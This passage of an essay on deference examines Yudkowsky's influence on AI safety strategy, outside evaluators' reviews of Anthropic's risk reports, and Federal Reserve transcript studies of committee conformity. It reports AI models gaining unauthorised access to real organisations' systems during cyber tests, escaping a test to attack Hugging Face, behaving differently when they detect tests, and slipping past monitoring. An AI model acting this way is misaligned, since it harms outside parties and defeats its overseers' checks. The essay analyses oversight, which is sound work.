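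Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought many people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight, but he still considered Garfinkel's conclusion plainly wrong. He wrote that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for someone breaking new ground, and that people with cleaner records mostly have them because they never made big claims. He suggested using a thinker's standing to decide which ideas to take seriously, while allowing for overconfidence in the thinker's probabilities.

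He also noticed a problem with comparing track records. People who report all-things-considered views will look more accurate than people who report independent impressions, because their views incorporate other people's judgments. If newcomers then defer to whoever looks most accurate, they will defer to people who are already deferring, and the original thinkers will lose influence.

Rohin Shah, another researcher, replied that anyone who has to make decisions today needs the probabilities. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, work to stop a pandemic from ending humanity makes a difference in only one case in 10,000. If the risk from AI is under 50%, the same work keeps more than half its value.

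Ngo eventually answered in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022) that money and effort should be divided among several worldviews, with each recommending how to spend its share. Shah thought this reasonable but said it left Garfinkel's question open. How much weight Yudkowsky deserved still mattered, because cutting his share from 50% to 30% would redirect a fifth of all resources.

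Garfinkel's examples make a decent case that Yudkowsky tends to overstate his confidence, and Ngo agreed that he does. The examples are weak evidence that he is no more reliable than other experts, because Garfinkel picked them as mistakes and they can't show how often Yudkowsky was right. Under Ngo's proposal, a mistaken worldview would misdirect only its own share of the field's work, an advantage that neither side stressed.

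### Whether deference cost the field a strategy

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who wrote *Dangers of deference*, argues in *The problem of graceful deference* (2025) that people trying to reduce the risk from AI put too much effort into technical research and too little into "social victory", meaning persuading everyone not to build the technology. He considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject, but he blames the imbalance on many people deferring to Yudkowsky at once.

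Benson-Tilsen's remedy is for people to keep deferring but to say that they are doing so. When people asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he gave an elaborate justification, but he now wishes he had said it was mainly because Yudkowsky worked on it. A listener can check whether Yudkowsky really holds a view and then argue with him, but can't argue with a vague consensus. Benson-Tilsen thinks the same applies to the belief that human-level AI is less than a decade away, which he says is less of a consensus than it seems.

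There is good evidence that the field did neglect persuasion. Three of McLean's interviewees said it had underestimated public outreach and policy, and that most people in it had long considered governance a dead end. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), Katja Grace reported a notable lack of interest in actively slowing AI down, though she cautioned that she was describing her own corner of a big community.

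The evidence that deference caused the neglect is weaker. McLean's interviewees offered other explanations. Bernardi blamed a general mistrust of governments and too little faith that people could coordinate. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought that researchers wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work. People with those attitudes could have neglected politics without any leader. They may also have been attracted to Yudkowsky because he shared their attitudes, in which case those attitudes would explain both his influence and their neglect of politics.

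Yudkowsky changed course in March 2023, when he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. In 2024 MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority, explaining that it had become more pessimistic about solving the technical problem in time and somewhat more hopeful about international agreements. If the field had simply been following Yudkowsky, it should have moved with him, but three of the four interviewees who gave McLean a view on campaigning for a pause thought it a bad idea. The early recruits had technical careers by then, so his original influence could have persisted after he changed his mind, but deference to his current views doesn't explain much of what researchers do now.

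The early strategy may not have been a mistake, either. In the discussion of *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, one reader blamed the neglect of policy largely on Yudkowsky but thought the technical focus might have been right at the time. He argued that the early members had little political talent and would probably have failed at policy work. One of Benson-Tilsen's readers worried that warnings about AI had mostly drawn talented young people into building it. If so, a bigger campaign might have drawn in more.

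Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these forums, objected that people making a career of AI safety should not have deferred on strategy at all. He listed several mistakes that he said had seemed obvious to him at the time and that he had argued against in posts, such as Yudkowsky's belief that a small team could win a race to build safe AI. His dissent was public, as Rajan's warning at Jackson Hole had been. Benson-Tilsen answered that each of these questions was a career's work, that he had told dozens of newcomers to defer less, and that his essay was about how to limit the harm from the deference that remains.

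Saying "I think this because Yudkowsky does" would prevent the double counting in the example of Dora, Emil and Fay. It would do much less to get people working on a neglected strategy. If a hundred researchers work on the same approach and admit that they are following one man, the other approaches still have nobody working on them. The admission might persuade a few to try another approach, or show a funder which ones are neglected, but somebody still has to act on it. People may also be reluctant to admit that they are deferring. Benson-Tilsen himself observes that people who hold a view because others do often invent reasons for it, since admitting the truth is embarrassing.

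### Concern among researchers without company ties

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander disputes the claim that AI companies warn of catastrophe to sell their products or win favourable regulation. His main evidence is that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at big AI conferences. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control, at 10% or more. He adds that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began campaigning in 2023, and that several people have left AI companies to raise the alarm, some giving up large sums.

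This is a strong answer to the charge, because an academic with no shares in Anthropic gains nothing when its valuation rises, and someone who gives up millions of dollars to criticise a company is unlikely to be advertising it.

These people may all be right, but Alexander's evidence can't show that they reached their views separately. Some of it suggests that they didn't, because they have been talking to one another for years. To show that Dario Amodei worried about AI before he had a company, Alexander cites a 62-page record of a 2013 strategy discussion between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others. Christiano, whom Alexander lists among those who left OpenAI and warned of the dangers, had worked with Amodei on its small safety team. Christiano and Kokotajlo, who is also on that list, are two of the five people whom respondents to Clarke and McCaffary's survey most often named as authorities.

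The 1,580 conference researchers are more likely to give independent estimates, since most have probably never belonged to that circle. But survey answers usually take other people's opinions into account, so a researcher who says 10% may be reasoning from her own work or from the fact that Hinton is worried. By the formula for correlated estimates, if shared influence gave the researchers' errors a correlation of only 0.1, the average of all 1,580 estimates would be about as precise as the average of ten independent ones.

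Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried. People with a common background can therefore reach different conclusions, though LeCun runs an AI company and has a commercial interest of his own. Hinton and Bengio's change of mind also gives their view some weight. Garfinkel noted that people who adopt a pioneer's view after doubting it have shown some open-mindedness, which the pioneer has had less occasion to show.

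A future survey could easily test how independent researchers' views are. It could ask respondents which of the well-known arguments they had read and whose estimates they already knew, then compare the answers of people who knew many with those of people who knew none. If the two groups gave similar estimates, copying would be a less likely explanation for the agreement.

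## Trusted AI companies and the outside evaluators who check them

An AI company's claim that its own model is safe is much harder to dispute than Yudkowsky's or Cotra's published writing about AI, because the company holds most of the evidence, such as training records, internal tests and logs of what the model did. Outsiders have to trust the company or someone it has given access to that evidence. If a good reputation makes people less inclined to check, the effect should show up in how they treat these companies' safety claims.

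Anthropic is the natural test case because its founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose, and no rival has built as much of its public image on caution.

### The charge that a safety image buys latitude

In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively and even to defy the US government. In April 2026, Anthropic judged a model called Mythos Preview too dangerous to release to the public, largely because it was so good at hacking. Two months later it released Fable, a version of Mythos with guardrails. Thompson accepts that the slow roll-out may have been warranted and finds the company's decisions understandable, but he thinks the way it justifies them is unusual.

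In November about 90 people signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. According to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised the statement and released it a day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. Supporters ranged from AI safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's head, described the danger as "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

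The complaints about pledges and lobbying have a factual basis. In 2023 Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised specific safety measures as its models became more capable. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause on its own if it could not keep the risk acceptable. In October a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices leaked. The bill would have overridden much of the states' AI law. The company's head of federal affairs said the draft was a partial translation of proposals it had been making publicly for months. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, was not reassured. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he thought it a bad sign that Anthropic would open with such a compromise.

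But neither Thompson nor the signatories show that anyone checked Anthropic less because of its image. Thompson's argument is about what the company permits itself, and a company can be too sure of its own virtue even if everybody else distrusts it.

The US government was strict with Anthropic. In June, citing national security, it ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which forced Anthropic to switch both models off for every customer. The government apparently believed that someone had found a way around Fable's guardrails. Thompson notes that the report of this seems to have come from Amazon, an Anthropic investor with every reason to want the company to look safe.

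Customers are a better place to look for reduced scrutiny. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) writes in the *Fortune* article *Berkeley Law professor* that Anthropic sells "trust and predictability", mainly to businesses such as banks, insurers and drugmakers. A bank that picks Claude because its maker seems careful might do less testing of its own. This would be easy enough to check by comparing how much security testing the same bank does before adopting Claude and before adopting a rival's model, but nobody seems to have done so.

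### Amodei's defence

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, listed nine reasons to wonder what kind of company Anthropic was. They included deals for $500 billion of computing power, the weaker scaling policy, the draft bill, and a letter to Congress in which the company blamed hacking by its models on a misconfiguration rather than on the models' goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back.

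Amodei answered at length, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces the reply. Amodei thanked Calvin and wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size were not "harshly criticized basically every day". He conceded that the company had made mistakes, such as its handling of the letter and the bill. He defended the change to the scaling policy as necessary flexibility. Then he gave his own list of things Anthropic had done in the past year that helped safety and cost it business:

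- supporting SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, when regulation was unpopular
- putting strict filters against biological weapons on its models
- delaying the release of Mythos
- clashing with the Defense Department
- backing export controls and refusing to sell to Chinese companies

He argued that these far outweighed Calvin's examples. Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", is to show that AI can be built responsibly so that rivals have to do the same. In his experience, this works much better if the company is at the frontier, which is why Anthropic builds the technology it warns about.

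Costly choices are good evidence of sincerity, because a company that cared only about money would make fewer of them, but they are weaker evidence if the company gets some of the money back. Gadinis points out that Anthropic's share prospectus opens with a letter in which the founders say the company had held back its most capable model, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". A sacrifice that a company describes so prominently to investors is partly an investment in its reputation. Mowshowitz suspects that circumstances left Anthropic little choice in several of the cases on the list, though he doesn't think any of them was a nefarious scheme.

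Sincerity also doesn't guarantee reliability. Hardly anyone doubted that Greenspan wanted a sound banking system. The biological filters on Amodei's list illustrate the difference. Two months before he wrote, Anthropic had disclosed an 11-month gap during which the filters were off for 133 million exchanges between its models and contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The company also marked down the assessment it had published in February. Contractors are a smaller group than the public, so the gap may have done no harm. Still, anyone who trusted the February assessment because Anthropic was known to be strict about biological weapons was relying on an assessment that Anthropic itself no longer fully believed by August.

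### OpenAI's lost reputation

OpenAI once had a similar standing. It began in December 2015 as a non-profit whose founders promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, without needing to make money. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with and start helping any other safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. In 2019 it added a business that could raise money from investors, but left the non-profit's board in charge.

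That structure gave outsiders a reason to trust OpenAI, because the board could dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days under a mostly new board. Six months later Jan Leike, who had led the team working on how to control AI smarter than people, resigned and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The press then reported that departing employees had risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise OpenAI, and the company dropped those terms. In 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, in which the non-profit kept formal control but only about a quarter of the shares.

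Insiders had lost confidence much earlier, since Amodei and several colleagues had left OpenAI by the end of 2020. Gadinis sees the same pattern in corporate scandals from Enron to the crypto exchange FTX, where insiders knew well before anyone outside. For most of those years, OpenAI's good reputation can't have reduced outside checking of its models by much, because there was hardly any. But it may have made people feel that none was needed.

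A rough comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI today shows little sign that evaluators go easier on Anthropic because of its stronger reputation for safety. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the same evaluators asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI the same questions about the risk of their internal AI agents slipping out of control. In October METR also reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents and published an equally critical review of Anthropic's safety case. Anthropic may even receive more outside checking than its rivals because it invites more, though this leaves it in control of the invitations.

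### Critics and checkers

Almost everything on Calvin's list came from published policies, contracts and statements, and so did the complaints in the MisAnthropic Statement. Critics could assemble them without access to a model. This kind of public criticism is plentiful and doesn't depend on anybody's permission. Critics can find broken promises this way, but they can't find the flaws in a test that they haven't seen.

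Sharing records with an outside evaluator can help a company find its own mistakes, as an episode from the summer of 2026 shows. In July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found these cases by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It used AI agents for the search to save time, and the search missed a whole set of transcripts. Anthropic discovered the missing set in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found in it a fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned some 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

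METR hadn't found anything at that point. The company looked harder because it expected someone else to look, which is the reverse of the crowding-out seen in the market experiments. Firms tidy their accounts before an audit for the same reason, but the effect depends on their expecting the auditor to read them.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic periodically publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed parts of several, and each time it has accepted the conclusion but criticised the argument.

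In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed, with reservations, with Anthropic's view that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was "very low but not negligible". The next review, by METR (2026), covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report on whether AI might take over research and development. Anthropic's case relied on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR thought that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse and badly framed, and that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it.

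METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only Anthropic's evidence to rely on. It agreed because the model, Claude Opus 4.6, had by then been in public use for some time. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't do the research in question, and nobody had reported it automating any important field. Reviewers who judge a model before its release don't have evidence from public use.

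The August 2026 report dealt with misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its conclusion with eight claims, including these:

1. Its models probably can't do much harm without anyone noticing.
2. Severe misalignment that runs through everything a model does, and that nobody has detected, is very unlikely.
3. If a model were misaligned, safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. For the worst kind, misalignment that is both pervasive and undetected, Anthropic called this only "somewhat likely".

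Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, based on some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

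People who agree that a model's risk is low may disagree about why, and that disagreement matters more as models become more capable. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a catastrophe requires a model to be capable of causing one, to be badly misaligned, and to get past the safeguards. The chance that the model is capable enough is 1%. An optimist puts the other two chances at 5% and 20%, so the risk is 1 in 10,000. A sceptic who doesn't trust the tests puts them at 30% and 50%, so the risk is about 1 in 670. Both can honestly call that low. Now suppose the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough. The optimist's estimate rises to 1 in 200 and the sceptic's to about 1 in 13, and they now disagree about whether to build it.

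A reader who learns only that METR agreed with Anthropic will count two independent opinions, even though METR took much of its evidence from Anthropic. If the errors in the two assessments have a correlation of 0.8, the two count as about 1.1 independent assessments under the formula for correlated reviewers.

In November METR returned to the question of automated research, with far more access than before. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, the level of ability at which the company is supposed to become more careful. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report. Its reasons may have been good, but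 the company sets the threshold its own models are measured against.

METR works closely with Anthropic and still published some of the most damaging technical criticism the company has received, which does not look like deference. The evidence is against the idea that outside evaluators of a trusted company stop thinking for themselves, at least when they are specialists who sign a written review.

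### Who sets the terms

Anthropic decided what METR could see and, to varying degrees, what it could publish. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) produced its assessment under an unpaid agreement and largely from information that Anthropic supplied. Within two months the terms had changed a great deal:

| Review | What the reviewers had | What Anthropic could do to the text |
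|---|---|---|
| METR, September 2026, on Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, one interview, and ten business days to test the model | Review and edit it, with METR approving the final wording |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026, on misalignment | The internal version of the risk report | Veto it or redact any part (it redacted nothing) |
| METR, November 2026, on automated research | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information, with METR free to disclose that it had |

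The terms improved, but readers gained less than METR did. Alongside its November review, METR published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up research at the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster, which is a real concern for anyone worried about a race. METR could still state its conclusions freely and describe what was missing. But when an evaluator is allowed to see more, more of its evidence may be too sensitive to print, and readers have to take more on trust.

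Trust in the company then depends on trust in METR. Journalists and officials who would not accept Anthropic's word about its own models may accept METR's, though few of them could check what METR says. METR is becoming a celebrated authority itself, and the five premises apply to it as much as to any company.

### A mistake that the testers shared

The break-ins of 2026 are the closest AI has come to a shared blind spot. Besides Anthropic's four cases, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI's own monitoring failed to flag what they were doing. Then, on 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions in one of the institute's hacking exercises. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people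 and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

All three testers ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic called this standard for such tests, and OpenAI said it had done so intentionally. The practice makes sense if the aim is to measure what a model could do if misused, but it relies on the model staying inside the test. At Anthropic, a misconfiguration had connected the test to the open internet, though the model had been told it had no access. The British testers had deliberately allowed internet access, which was their usual practice then but no longer is. Two rival companies and a government institute had all underestimated the danger that a model would act outside its test.

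The testers shared a professional habit, which explains more of this blind spot than admiration for a leader does. The British institute wasn't copying Anthropic out of awe, just as the banks that fitted their models to the same twenty good years weren't copying Greenspan. All four of Anthropic's cases also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so one configuration error by that partner could affect all of them. A second evaluator with the same habits would probably not have helped.

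One company's mistakes could spread more directly if rivals copy its policies. Gadinis mentions that two rival laboratories adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's scaling policy within months of its publication. If that policy ties a safety measure to the wrong warning sign, the rivals may have copied the error. But they might otherwise have had no policy at all, and Anthropic would count their copying as its race to the top working as intended.

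Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, drew a blunter conclusion from the incidents. "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models," he told reporters in September. He was speaking as lead author of a paper whose co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, but working with the companies had evidently not made him deferential.

### Few evaluators, with ties to the companies

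Only a handful of organisations can do this work. Besides METR, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio, a specialist in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face and others. Sharing one evaluator is efficient because METR can compare companies and apply what it learns at one to the next. But any danger METR tends to overlook goes unnoticed at all of them, just as one mistaken capital rule affects every bank it covers. If several evaluators worked separately, a warning from any one could reach all the companies.

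In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw at will, and is too close to the people it checks. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. By comparison, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would have to step aside.

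Gyges is right that METR can't compel anything. The concern about friendship is weaker than it sounds, because METR's reviews have been harsher than one would expect from captured friends. It is still the right concern, because Kwak's cultural capture works through shared circles and shared assumptions and wouldn't show up as flattery. An evaluator whose friends all think a certain danger is far-fetched may overlook it while reviewing everything else severely.

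Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly, and Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, a standard Accenture doesn't obviously meet.

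Anthropic has been open about the conflict. It says that governments or a shared pool should fund evaluation, and that it is paying because neither arrangement exists yet. Companies would contribute to the pool, which would choose the evaluators, so no evaluator would lose income by displeasing one company. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which relied on fees from the firms it regulated, illustrates why that matters. But a pool would not address friendships, and it would add independent opinions only if it paid for evaluators who had trained in different places.

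Outside evaluators' access at OpenAI has also depended on the company's goodwill. For one investigation of its agents' behaviour in 2026, OpenAI at first gave METR two days on its premises. When the data proved insufficient, it invited the investigators back twice. OpenAI deserves credit for that, but it was not obliged to do so.

### The dispute over testing in Britain

Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing. The decision raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review the most advanced models, under a testing framework whose details the Trump administration had kept secret.

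The timing looked bad because the institute had published its embarrassing findings about Mythos 5 five weeks earlier, and a company trying to avoid another such report would have acted the same way. But other motives are plausible. In June the US government had barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, which might well have made the company hesitate to give an unreleased model to a foreign government.

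Anthropic published its account of the August incident on 23 October, alongside an independent report on the institute's website. The account suggests that the company had not broken off relations with the institute. In it, Anthropic accepts that the model's actions went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people. It also points out that the institute had deliberately left internet access on.

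Whatever the motive, the institute could test the model only if Anthropic agreed. This matters more than the loss of one report, because the institute is one of the few evaluators that take no money from AI companies and are outside their social circles. METR had published its assessment of Mythos 5.1 eight days earlier, so outside checking hadn't stopped, but it had become less varied. A good reputation may make it easier for a company to refuse a tester, but one case isn't enough to tell. That would require knowing how often less trusted companies refuse and what consequences they face.

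### Evaluators inside the company

In a September 2026 essay on slowing down AI development, Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators started work there in October and are free to publish without a company veto.

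This addresses a weakness in earlier evaluations. A tester who gets a finished model for ten days won't learn about a shortcut that engineers took in training three months before, but someone who can read the internal messages and talk to the staff might. Gadinis thinks Anthropic most needs this help with monitoring. In its prospectus, the company warned that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring doesn't cover every use, and that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code.

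Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. Those supervisors have the legal power to order a bank to change course, while METR can only publish, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. The precedent is also less encouraging than he may have intended. Some of the Federal Reserve's own bank supervisors saw the danger in mortgages before 2008, but supervisors hardly ever attended the meetings where the Fed decided policy. How much embedded evaluators achieve will depend a good deal on who has to listen to them.

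Ajeya Cotra, whom AI forum readers most often named as their source on timelines, thinks auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that auditors need settled standards, and none exist for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them. Cotra would rather have the evidence made public. She argues that if a few insiders judge it in private, nobody else can learn from their judgments or correct them, and the field will never develop standards.

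Other observers share her doubts. In the NPR report *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) found that both the science of these tests and the independence of the people who run them were open to question. Anthropic responds to demands for openness by saying that some of the evidence would help people with bad intentions and some is commercially sensitive. The danger of misuse is a good reason to withhold a recipe for a pathogen, but not to withhold how often a monitoring system missed something. Claims of commercial secrecy are harder for outsiders to judge, since only the company and its evaluator know what was redacted.

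Embedded evaluators will also get to know the staff and hear their reasoning every day. This contact will help them learn what is going on, but similar contact led bank regulators to see things as bankers did. METR could measure the effect on its own people. Before starting work inside a company, an evaluator could write down her estimate of the chance that a specific company claim is wrong, then update it each month. Colleagues who had never worked inside could make the same estimate from the same documents. If the embedded evaluators' estimates fell steadily below their colleagues', METR would have to work out whether they had learned something the documents leave out or had just become used to the company.

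## Why committee members hold back disagreement

An evaluator who still has doubts about a trusted company or leader can correct other people's mistakes only if she voices those doubts. The fifth premise is that such evaluators often keep quiet. Testing this requires a record of what members of an oversight body said in private and how they voted in public. The best such record comes from the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which has nearly complete transcripts going back to the mid-1970s.

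The FOMC has up to 19 members. Seven are governors in Washington, whom the US president nominates, and 12 run the regional Reserve Banks. All join the discussion, but only 12 vote at any one meeting. At meetings under Greenspan, members first took turns describing the economy while the chairman said little. He then opened the policy discussion by recommending what to do about interest rates, and the others responded.

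Committee members disagree with decisions far more often than they vote against them. In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) collected 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Of these recommendations, 22% differed from the committee's decision, but only 7% of formal votes were dissents.

A member who argues for a higher interest rate and then votes for the chairman's has still told the committee what she thinks. The premise is that members keep some doubts to themselves, and transcripts can't record those. Researchers therefore look for times when members had more to lose by speaking up, and check whether they said less.

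### Hiding evidence to look competent

The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen worked out why an expert might hide evidence even if nobody threatens her. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) summarises their models, in which an expert sees some private evidence and makes a report. She cares how outsiders will judge her ability once they learn the truth.

Suppose everyone thinks a product has a 10% chance of being dangerous. An inspector is equally likely to be skilled, with tests that are right 90% of the time, or unskilled, with tests that are right half the time. She doesn't know which she is, so she expects her tests to be right 70% of the time. Her test result is "dangerous", which raises the chance of danger from 10% to about 21%. If outsiders take her report at face value, they will think she is 64% likely to be skilled if the report turns out to be right and 17% likely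 if it turns out to be wrong.

- If she reports "dangerous", she has a 21% chance of being right, and her expected reputation is 26%.
- If she reports "safe", she has a 79% chance of being right, and her expected reputation is 54%.

So she reports "safe". Her evidence would have doubled the estimated risk, which might have been enough to justify another test, though it would not have changed anyone's best guess. Once outsiders realise that inspectors in her position say "safe" whatever they find, they learn nothing from her report. With these numbers, she reports a bad result honestly only if people already thought danger at least 30% likely. Inspectors who worry about their reputations thus hold back warnings about the dangers that everyone considers remote.

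A trusted chair can cause the same silence by changing what everyone expects. An inspector whose test contradicts a more reliable chair should still think the chair is probably right, as in an informational cascade, so agreeing is also more likely to help her reputation. This happens even if the experts' evidence is independent, unlike in Scharfstein and Stein's model of reputational herding.

Having the chair speak last would help only partly, because the first inspectors to speak can silence the rest in the same way. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that reordering the speakers can recover only some of the lost information.

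Other models predict the opposite, because experts who know they are good may exaggerate their differences to show it. Evidence is needed to tell which effect is stronger in a real committee.

### The transcripts of 1993

If members hold back to protect their reputations, they should hold back more when outsiders can read what they say. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) describes how the Fed came to provide a test of this. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and had kept typed transcripts. Members believed that the staff recorded over the tapes, and most did not learn of the transcripts until October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. An earlier version (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2014) quotes one regional president as saying on a conference call that month, "Until 10 minutes ago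 I had no awareness" of the detailed transcripts.

The Fed soon agreed to publish past transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to future ones. Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Because the change surprised members and was unrelated to the quality of their debate, researchers can compare what they said before and after it.

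Ellen Meade and David Stasavage first made this comparison in a 2008 study of 72 meetings held between 1989 and 1997. After the change, members were less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals, which they interpreted as conformity. Gardner and Woolley don't think this settles the matter, because disagreement was already low and fell only a little, the study covered a short period, and the members who joined during it were moderates. Greenspan may also have worked harder to get agreement.

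The longer record suggests that the fall in disagreement was not trivial, at least among governors. After accounting for economic forecasts and members' backgrounds, Iaryczower and colleagues estimated that governors' disagreement with the chair fell by about 10 percentage points, from 29%, and regional presidents' disagreement fell by about four points.

Hansen and colleagues dealt with turnover by following only the 19 people who were on the committee when the news came out. Because newcomers have more reputation to win or lose, they also compared members new to the Fed with veterans, as Hong and colleagues had done with stock analysts. This comparison removes the effect of anything that changed for the whole committee at once, such as the state of the economy.

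The researchers expected that publicity might make members prepare better, since outsiders would see who hadn't done the reading, but might also make them more anxious to fit in. Better preparation should show mainly in the discussion of the economy, which members prepare for in advance, and conformity in the policy discussion, where they react to the chairman. Software counted words, questions and numbers, and sorted what each person said into 40 topics.

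In the discussion of the economy, newcomers quoted 48% more numbers, relative to veterans, than before. They also ranged more widely than their colleagues. In the policy discussion they withdrew:

| Change in the policy discussion after 1993 | Average member | Newcomers, relative to colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | −29% | −52% |
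| Numbers quoted | +45% | +78% |

The average member also spoke about 30% more words, so the policy discussion shifted to fewer, longer speeches. Some of the fall in statements may have come from the Fed starting to lightly edit the transcripts, which could have removed short interjections. But editors had no obvious reason to cut newcomers' questions more than veterans'.

The evidence that newcomers disagreed less is weaker. Hansen and colleagues used each member's choice of topics to estimate how likely that member was to go along with Greenspan, and found that this likelihood rose slightly more for newcomers. When they used Meade and Stasavage's record of who had disagreed, the difference between newcomers and veterans was not statistically significant. So publicity seems to have made junior members ask fewer questions, and it may have made them object less.

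Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity, because newcomers became more influential. They measured influence by how closely a member's topics matched what colleagues talked about later. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan at the following meeting rose by 2% to 12%, depending on the method.

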